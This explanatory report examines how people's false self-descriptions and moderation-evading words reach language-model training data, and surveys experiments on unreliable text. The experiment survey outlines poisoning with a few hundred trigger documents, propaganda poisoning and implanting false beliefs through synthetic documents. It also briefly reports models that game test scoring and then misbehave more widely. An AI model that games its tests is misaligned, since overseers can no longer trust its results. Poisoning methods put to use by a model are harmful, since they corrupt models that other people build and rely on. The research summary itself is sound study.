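| 60 night nurses claim to be teachers | 140 | 43% | 160 | 38% |

Whether the nurses opt out or lie, the corpus equally understates how many nurses work nights. If they opt out, the remaining statements are all true and those about teachers are still representative, but lying makes the corpus misrepresent teachers too.

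A developer could correct for the missing nurses if it knew who they were. Half of the night nurses have left, so counting each remaining one twice restores the 60%. But the developer knows only how many accounts opted out, not how many belonged to night nurses, and training on the opted-out chats to find out would defeat the purpose of the setting. Extra weight also can't help if every member of a group has left. To correct for the lies, the developer would have to notice that teachers rarely work nights and move 60 people from one group to the other.

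An easy way to opt out may still make the remaining chats more truthful. If the 60 nurses would otherwise have lied, the corpus lacks accurate information about them either way, but their opting out keeps the false statements out. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offer temporary or incognito chats, which the companies leave out of training. Someone might use these for anything sensitive and use ordinary chats for recipes and spreadsheets. The corpus would then contain true statements about that person but misrepresent what they use a chatbot for.

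These chat settings don't affect public posts, so a person who opts out of training in ChatGPT and lies on a public forum contributes the lies to training data but not their chats.

### From "suicide" to "unalive"

People also change their wording to get past moderation software, and some of their substitutes have entered general use. On TikTok and other video platforms, many users write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they expect the platform to restrict posts containing those words. The word has since spread to places without moderation software. In 2024, a sign at the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle stated that the singer Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself".

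A language model can learn such a word from its context. Sentences about someone who "unalived himself" mention depression, funerals and grieving relatives, as sentences about suicide do, so the model comes to treat the two expressions alike. Some posts also explain the word. A model trained when only a few people used the word would have had fewer examples to learn from, but the parts "un" and "alive" would still have given it a strong hint.

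Filtering can speed this up. OpenAI's summary lists keyword rules among the methods the company may use to remove illegal material. Suppose a developer applied a crude keyword filter to 1,000 posts about suicide, of which 900 use the usual word and 100 use "unalive". If the filter removed 80% of the posts with the usual word and none of those with "unalive", 180 and 100 would remain. The share using "unalive" would rise from 10% before filtering to about 36% in the next model's training data.

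In this case, training undoes the evasion only because the writers wanted other people to understand them. Everyone uses the same substitute for the same meaning and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Dana, by contrast, doesn't want readers to work out that she is 31 when she claims to be 58, and another woman of 31 might claim to be 19. Without a shared code, a model can learn only that some stated ages don't fit the rest of the text.

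A few kinds of personal evasion resemble "unalive". If members of a support group all called their illness "the lodger" to hide it from outsiders, their posts would still discuss its symptoms and treatment. With enough of those posts in a corpus, a model could connect "the lodger" with the illness, and the members would need a new name for it. A single writer's private code is safer because it may appear too rarely for a model to learn.

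### The missing estimate of scale

There is no established estimate of what share of the self-descriptions in a training corpus are false. Outsiders can't calculate it for the leading commercial models, because they don't know which sites the text came from. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, examined developers' summaries when enforcement of the EU rule began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the official template asks for the main domains. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages it contained.

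More summaries have appeared since. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 of them and 46 models that the group thinks should have one but don't. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

An estimate would need at least four quantities:

- the number of true and false statements that people make about themselves in posts and in chats
- the proportion of each that reaches the developer, after opt-outs and the choices of website owners
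- the proportion of each that survives filtering and rewriting
- how often the developer uses text from each source in training, since it may repeat some sources and take only a sample from others

If F and T are the numbers of false and true statements, and p and q are the proportions of each that end up in the corpus, the false share is

pF / (pF + qT).

Repeated sources would need extra weight. Surveys give none of these quantities directly. They usually count people who have ever lied, whereas a corpus contains statements. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people have lied about themselves online, close to the rate in Cloaked's survey, and that each of the 1,000 has made ten statements about themselves in public posts. The same survey result is compatible with very different corpora:

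| Assumption | False share of statements in the corpus |
|---|---|
| The 300 lied only in sign-up forms | 0% |
| Each of the 300 lied in one of their ten statements | 3% |
| The same, but filters keep 90% of false statements and 60% of true ones | 4.4% |
| The 300 post five times as much as the others and lie in a tenth of their statements | 6.8% |

Multiplying one survey's percentage by another's also assumes that the two behaviours are unrelated. Suppose that 30% of chatbot users lie about themselves and 7% opt out of training. If everyone who opts out also lies, liars make up 25% of the remaining users. If none of them lie, the figure is 32%. Surveys that ask about only one behaviour can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Most of the surveys covered British or American adults in the past few years, while GPT-6 Astra's corpus includes many languages and pages collected since 2013.

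Researchers could start with models whose developers disclose more. AIAL gives its top grade for transparency to some models from the French company Pleias, and an A to Apertus, a Swiss public project. In a corpus that keeps usernames, researchers could count the writers who contradict themselves, for example by giving ages in two posts that don't match the time between them. Some of these writers would be joking, quoting someone else or writing fiction. The count would also miss Dana, who had never stated her real age before she claimed to be 58.

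A better method would be to recruit people willing to prove their age and home town and reveal their usernames, then find their posts in the corpus and check what they claimed. This would measure false claims directly, including consistent ones. It would probably still undercount them, because the people who most want to avoid being profiled are unlikely to volunteer.

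## Training experiments: what language models learn from false or unreliable text

The effect of false self-descriptions depends on how many reach the training data and how models learn from unreliable text. Researchers study that learning by training models on false text they wrote themselves, so they know which statements are false. Most of these experiments test what a model learns about the world or about named people. None appears to use text that real people changed to avoid profiling.

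### Learning which sources to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to distrust a source. They used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random aliases such as "xyz". Separate documents stated which person each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings with no prior meaning.

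1. **Stage one.** The model trains on tagged statements and on questions with answers. A statement with the reliable tag links xyz to Cleopatra, and in the answers xyz was a queen. A statement with the unreliable tag links abc to Socrates, but in the answers abc lived in the UK.
2. **Stage two.** The model trains only on new statements. One with the reliable tag links bgn to Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag links qwe to Curie. The data contain no questions about bgn or qwe, so only the tags hint at which statement to believe.
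3. **Test.** The researchers ask the model about the new aliases, for example what qwe did.

The model's answers agreed with new statements tagged reliable more often than with those tagged unreliable. The difference was small but statistically significant. During training, the model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of statement equally well, so the tags affected only how much it used the statements to answer questions.

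A forum's name could work like a tag. If other text often contradicts what members say about themselves, a later model may rely less on new claims from that forum, even if no one has labelled the lies. But this requires the contradictions to be in the training data, and no other document gives Dana's real age.

When a model discounts a source, it also learns less from that source's true statements. In one variant of the experiment, each tag was a reliable guide for only some of the people. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned false statements with the reliable tag more strongly than true statements with the unreliable one. By the same logic, a model would learn less from an honest person's posts if they appeared on a forum full of liars, and more from a liar's posts if everyone else on the forum was honest. When the tags were right only half the time, they made no difference.

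The effect disappeared when the researchers put the words of the statements in certain orders, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In one test, the model did better on statements with a third tag, which it had never seen before, than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which reversed when they combined the two stages. If real text worked the same way, a model might rely on a forum it had not seen before as much as on one with a good record.

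### Two biographies of one person

Real documents rarely carry such clear tags, but models can also respond to style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details. One woman was born in Nanjing in the newspaper-style texts and in Paris in the novel-style ones. After training on five texts of each kind per person, the model LLaMA-2 7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the social-media version in 60.7% of test statements, and the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the misspelt one in 59.5%. A model with no preference would score 50%.

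The preference for newspapers over social media was strongest for dates of birth, at 77.6%, and weaker for birthplaces, at 58.5%. It also grew with model size. This could favour evasive text written by software, because a tidy false biography might influence a model more than an honest one full of spelling mistakes.

Li and colleagues traced these preferences to agreement with other data. When they attributed texts to invented newspapers, the model preferred whichever newspapers usually agreed with the rest of the training set. They could also cancel or reverse a preference by changing which texts agreed with the majority. Relying on consensus in this way helps a model only while most people tell the truth.

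When training text contains two conflicting accounts and nothing favours either, a model may keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four language models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had a second biography that gave a different university or employer. The researchers decoded each model's provisional answer at successive layers, the steps in which it processes text. For people with two biographies, a model settled on an answer in the middle layers, then became uncertain in the last few as the competing answer gained probability. A comparison model trained on only one biography of each person kept growing more confident.

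These experiments concern facts that models store about named individuals. If Dana were a public figure, and one biography placed her in Hull while another falsely placed her in Bristol, a model might well become unsure which was right. It would not have corrected the lie, because it would be just as unsure if the Bristol biography were true.

### How many documents it takes to implant a falsehood

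In the experiments with two biographies, the models had not previously learned about the people. Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to change what a model has already learned. They have one language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a falsehood were true, then train another model on them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 falsehoods this way, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, and belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Beyond that, more documents still increased belief in the least plausible falsehoods.

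Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models did more than repeat the claim. They asked the models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also told models that they had just been trained on something false, and had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

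The plausibility of a false claim strongly affected how fully models adopted it. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used this law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The most plausible falsehoods were reports of recent events that the model had no other information about. In a smaller model, classifiers trained to detect implanted falsehoods from the model's internal activity could not tell these reports from true statements.

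The variety of documents also mattered. With the total held at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of the same account worked about as well on direct questions as a mixture of document types, but the mixture was much better at getting the model to apply the falsehood to related problems.

Dana's claim to be a 58-year-old gardener from Bristol is as plausible as the false news reports. But she makes it in a few posts, not in thousands of documents of many kinds. She also says nothing false about dialect in them. To implant the belief that "tenfoot" is a Bristol word in this way, people would have to write thousands of documents that treated it as one.

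Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents seemed. Models believed the falsehoods about equally whether the documents cited prestigious institutions, obscure ones or none, but somewhat less when everyday language replaced technical language. These results limit what one can conclude from the experiments on tags and newspaper style. Those experiments trained models on conflicting accounts from different sources, whereas the synthetic documents all supported the same falsehood. The source may affect what a model believes mainly when accounts conflict.

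A model may not act on a belief implanted by training. Some models that learn to cheat on tests by exploiting flaws in the scoring go on to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on about 56,000 documents describing such cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent this wider misbehaviour. A profiler might similarly learn from many articles that people often lie about their age, but still treat the next age it reads as true.

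Training on a falsehood can also damage a model's grasp of other facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real, such as actual places, Hogwarts and a river invented for the experiment. Models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model becoming less accurate about everyone. But the training concentrated on one falsehood, and lies scattered thinly through a large corpus may do less harm.

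### Scattered lies and shared lies

Synthetic documents all support the same false claim, but people who lie to avoid profiling may not all tell the same lies. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether such consistency matters by training small language models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and all followed a single false rule in others.

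A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors in the data were random, and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the slightly shorter wording of the false solutions, not to a preference for them. The model therefore favored correct solutions when the errors were random, but not when they were consistent.

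The advantage persisted when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. These figures come from a slightly broader set of problems:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Probability of the correct solution if the model copied frequencies | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the model usually preferred whichever version was more common. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

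Scattered lies have a second weakness, even in unfiltered data, because they split among many false answers. Suppose 40 of 100 writers who use "tenfoot" truthfully name Hull, and the other 60 each name a different town. A model that copies these frequencies gives Hull 40% and each of the other towns 1%, so its best guess is still right. If all 60 liars name Bristol instead, its best guess is Bristol. Krestnikov warns that this splitting can make models look better at finding the truth than they are. When he compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time, the model appeared to prefer the truth in 87.4% of cases.

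Lies that follow a pattern are also harder to filter. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. Once models of up to 3 billion parameters could learn that pattern, the correct solution's share fell to about 43–45%. Similarly, if everyone who used "tenfoot" claimed to come from Bristol, the dialect word would predict the lie.

How far this applies to personal details is uncertain. A post about roses does not determine its writer's age the way a sum determines its answer. "Tenfoot" does point to Hull, so a model might filter out scattered false towns in posts that contain the word, but it would have less evidence against a false age in a post without cues. The smallest models also showed no preference for correct answers. Models did prefer the truth over one kind of consistent error, for reasons Krestnikov could not establish. A test on Wikipedia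 paragraphs supports the main result for consistent errors. When he swapped names systematically, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo", models did not prefer the true version.

### The number or the share of bad documents

Random personal lies make up a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of tokens, but a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that a tiny share is not always safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger, a phrase that makes a model behave in an unintended way. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016%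 of the training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted trigger.

This doesn't show that 250 people who lie about their age could mislead a model about age. A trigger is a phrase that ordinary text doesn't use, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the malicious documents, which all teach the same response. But "58" and "Bristol" appear in a vast number of honest posts, and people who lie about their age choose different ages.

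Suppose 10,000 posts in a corpus contain "tenfoot" and name the writer's home town. If 250 of them are lies and the rest truthfully name Hull, a model that copies the frequencies gives Hull a probability of 97.5%. If the corpus has only 300 such posts, the same 250 lies reduce that probability to less than 17%. The effect of personal lies therefore again depends on their share of the posts with the same cue, not of the whole corpus. The finding about triggers may fit this rule too, since the malicious documents contain nearly all the uses of the trigger phrase. Lies in posts with a rare dialect word could therefore have an effect that the same number of lies about age would not.

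In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that resembled public comments and consistently favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. This text shifted the models' preferences when it made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens, even though honest text about both companies already existed. After the models had learned to follow instructions, the smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

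Even 0.001% of a trillion tokens is 10 million tokens, far more than Dana's forum is likely to contribute. A coordinated campaign could produce that much text, but its members would have to say the same thing, and people who only want to mislead AI profiling have no reason to do that.

### Labelling sources during training

Developers could help a model discount unreliable text by marking where each document came from. Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text itself. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as

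p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, source) × p(source | text),

where the sum covers all possible sources. Suppose that "tenfoot" goes with Hull 98% of the time in a local newspaper and 60% of the time on a forum where many people evade profilers. If a passage could equally well come from either, a model gives Hull 79%. If the passage has a 90% chance of being a forum post, the figure drops to 64%.

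A writer, or the software she uses, can therefore change the source the model infers by changing the style. In the words of *Steerable by Design*, the inferred source "belongs to whoever writes the context". If each document had been labelled by source in training, the developer could put the newspaper's label before a question about "tenfoot" and get an answer close to 98%. The model would still have learned the forum's lies, but could keep them separate from the newspaper's facts.

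Some experiments suggest that labels help in this way. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training data were junk, and models stored much less of the useful knowledge in the remaining eighth. Adding a special marker to the useful documents reduced this effect, because the model could learn on its own that marked documents were worth storing.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that placing each page's web address before its text made training more efficient. The final 10% of training omitted the addresses so that the model would also work without them. Addresses converted into meaningless codes helped too, which suggests that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and also found that addresses sped up learning.

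At least one released model has already been trained with labels. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model's developers put a description of each document's type, language, subject and source before its text to make training more efficient, not to detect lies. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also tested putting labels after the document, which trains the model to predict them from the text. If those labels showed whether a self-description had been verified, this method could in principle teach a model to recognise suspect ones.

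For beliefs about groups, the most relevant result comes from *MAPLE* (2026), which kept web addresses and country labels in the training data, then tested the model on questions whose correct answer depends on the country. Including this information in training improved the answers modestly but consistently, beyond what the model gained from seeing a label only when it answered. Most of the benefit probably came from the addresses, which often reveal a country. A model trained this way might learn that a dialect word means one thing on a Hull website and another elsewhere.

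Training with labels also has a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known hidden properties. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties from short prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. A model that relied on labels in training might therefore be worse at profiling the writer of a single unlabelled post.

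Source labels can't distinguish Dana from an honest user of the same forum. Doing that would require a label for each account, or for each claim that someone had checked. None of these experiments labelled text by whether its writers had told the truth about themselves.

### When a claim conflicts with the cues

The remaining kind of belief is a model's guess about a writer as it processes her text. Some experiments have tested what happens to this guess when a writer's claims about herself conflict with other cues, but only in fully trained models. In the experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, when a user's stated identity conflicted with interests stereotypical of another group, the guess usually matched the stated identity.

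Cues had far more influence when users stated no identity. Stereotypically Asian interests raised the share of conversations in which Gemma's internal activity indicated an Asian user from 7.4% to 98.8%. In Llama, it rose from zero to 24.6%. Stated identities sometimes became harder to detect as a conversation continued. After six rounds of neutral conversation, the probes still found the user's stated age more than 90% of the time in Llama, but only 67% in OLMo.

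Neplenbroek and colleagues made the models follow users' claims more closely by adjusting the models' internal activity towards the stated group. After the adjustment, that group was the most probable one in over 77% of conversations. This protects honest users from stereotypes, but it would also make a model more confident in a false claim, such as Dana's claim to be 58.

Ordinary training may encourage models to accept claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that assumed false facts, placing the assumed fact before each document. They then gave the model new false facts in a prompt and asked simple questions. The share of answers that treated the fact as true, without mentioning the prompt, rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Forum threads have a similar structure, since one person states her age and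 the replies usually take it for granted. A model trained on enough of these threads might learn to take stated ages for granted too, whether or not they are true.

When users challenged the model, it accepted the fact less firmly than if it had trained on documents about that particular fact. Slocum and colleagues also found that models often abandoned a falsehood they had read only in a prompt when another model argued against it. A guess about Dana based on her claim might therefore change if someone pointed out the memory of 2011. Sutradhar and Roger also included true facts in the training data so that the data's format would not become a sign of falsehood. A forum whose members nearly always lied could provide such a sign.

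Warning a model that a source is unreliable may not stop the model from relying on it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer. Both became more likely to choose that answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time, which meant the answer had to be wrong. Similarly, a model might still rely on the ages given on a forum after a developer adds a note that they are often false.

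Trusting the cues instead would wrong some honest writers, such as the 17-year-old in the study by Lee whose formal style misled most models.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained models on text in which known proportions of people lie about themselves, then tested them on writers with verified details. Existing profiling datasets are of limited use for this because most have self-reported labels. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), which used one of them, calls for independently verified labels.

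A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Recruit writers from Hull and Bristol who can prove where they live, and collect their posts.
2. Make several copies of the collection. In each copy, change the stated town in a different proportion of the Hull posts, but leave the cues alone.
3. Train the same starting model separately on each copy.
4. Ask each model where new, verified writers live. Include honest writers, liars and people who name no town.

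The correct answer for a new writer depends on how common lying is. Suppose the cues in a post give a 90% chance of Hull and a 10% chance of Bristol, and the writer claims to be from Bristol. People from Bristol always tell the truth, and a proportion q of people from Hull claim to be from Bristol. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is from Hull is

0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1).

| Hull writers who claim Bristol (q) | A model that corrects for lying | A model that ignores claims | A model that takes claims as true |
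|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| 30% | 73% | 90% | 0% |

If lying became more common and a retrained model's answer stayed near zero, the model would be absorbing the lies. If the answer rose to about 90% even when only 2% of Hull writers lied, the model would be discounting claims so heavily that it misjudged most of the honest people from Bristol whose posts contained Hull cues. Testing the model on writers who name no town would show whether the false claims had also damaged its knowledge of dialect.

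The researchers could repeat the experiment to compare lies that all name Bristol with lies spread over fifty towns, and to compare training with and without a label for each forum. They could also add verified home towns to a small part of the training data, to see how many it takes before a model starts to correct for the lies in the rest.
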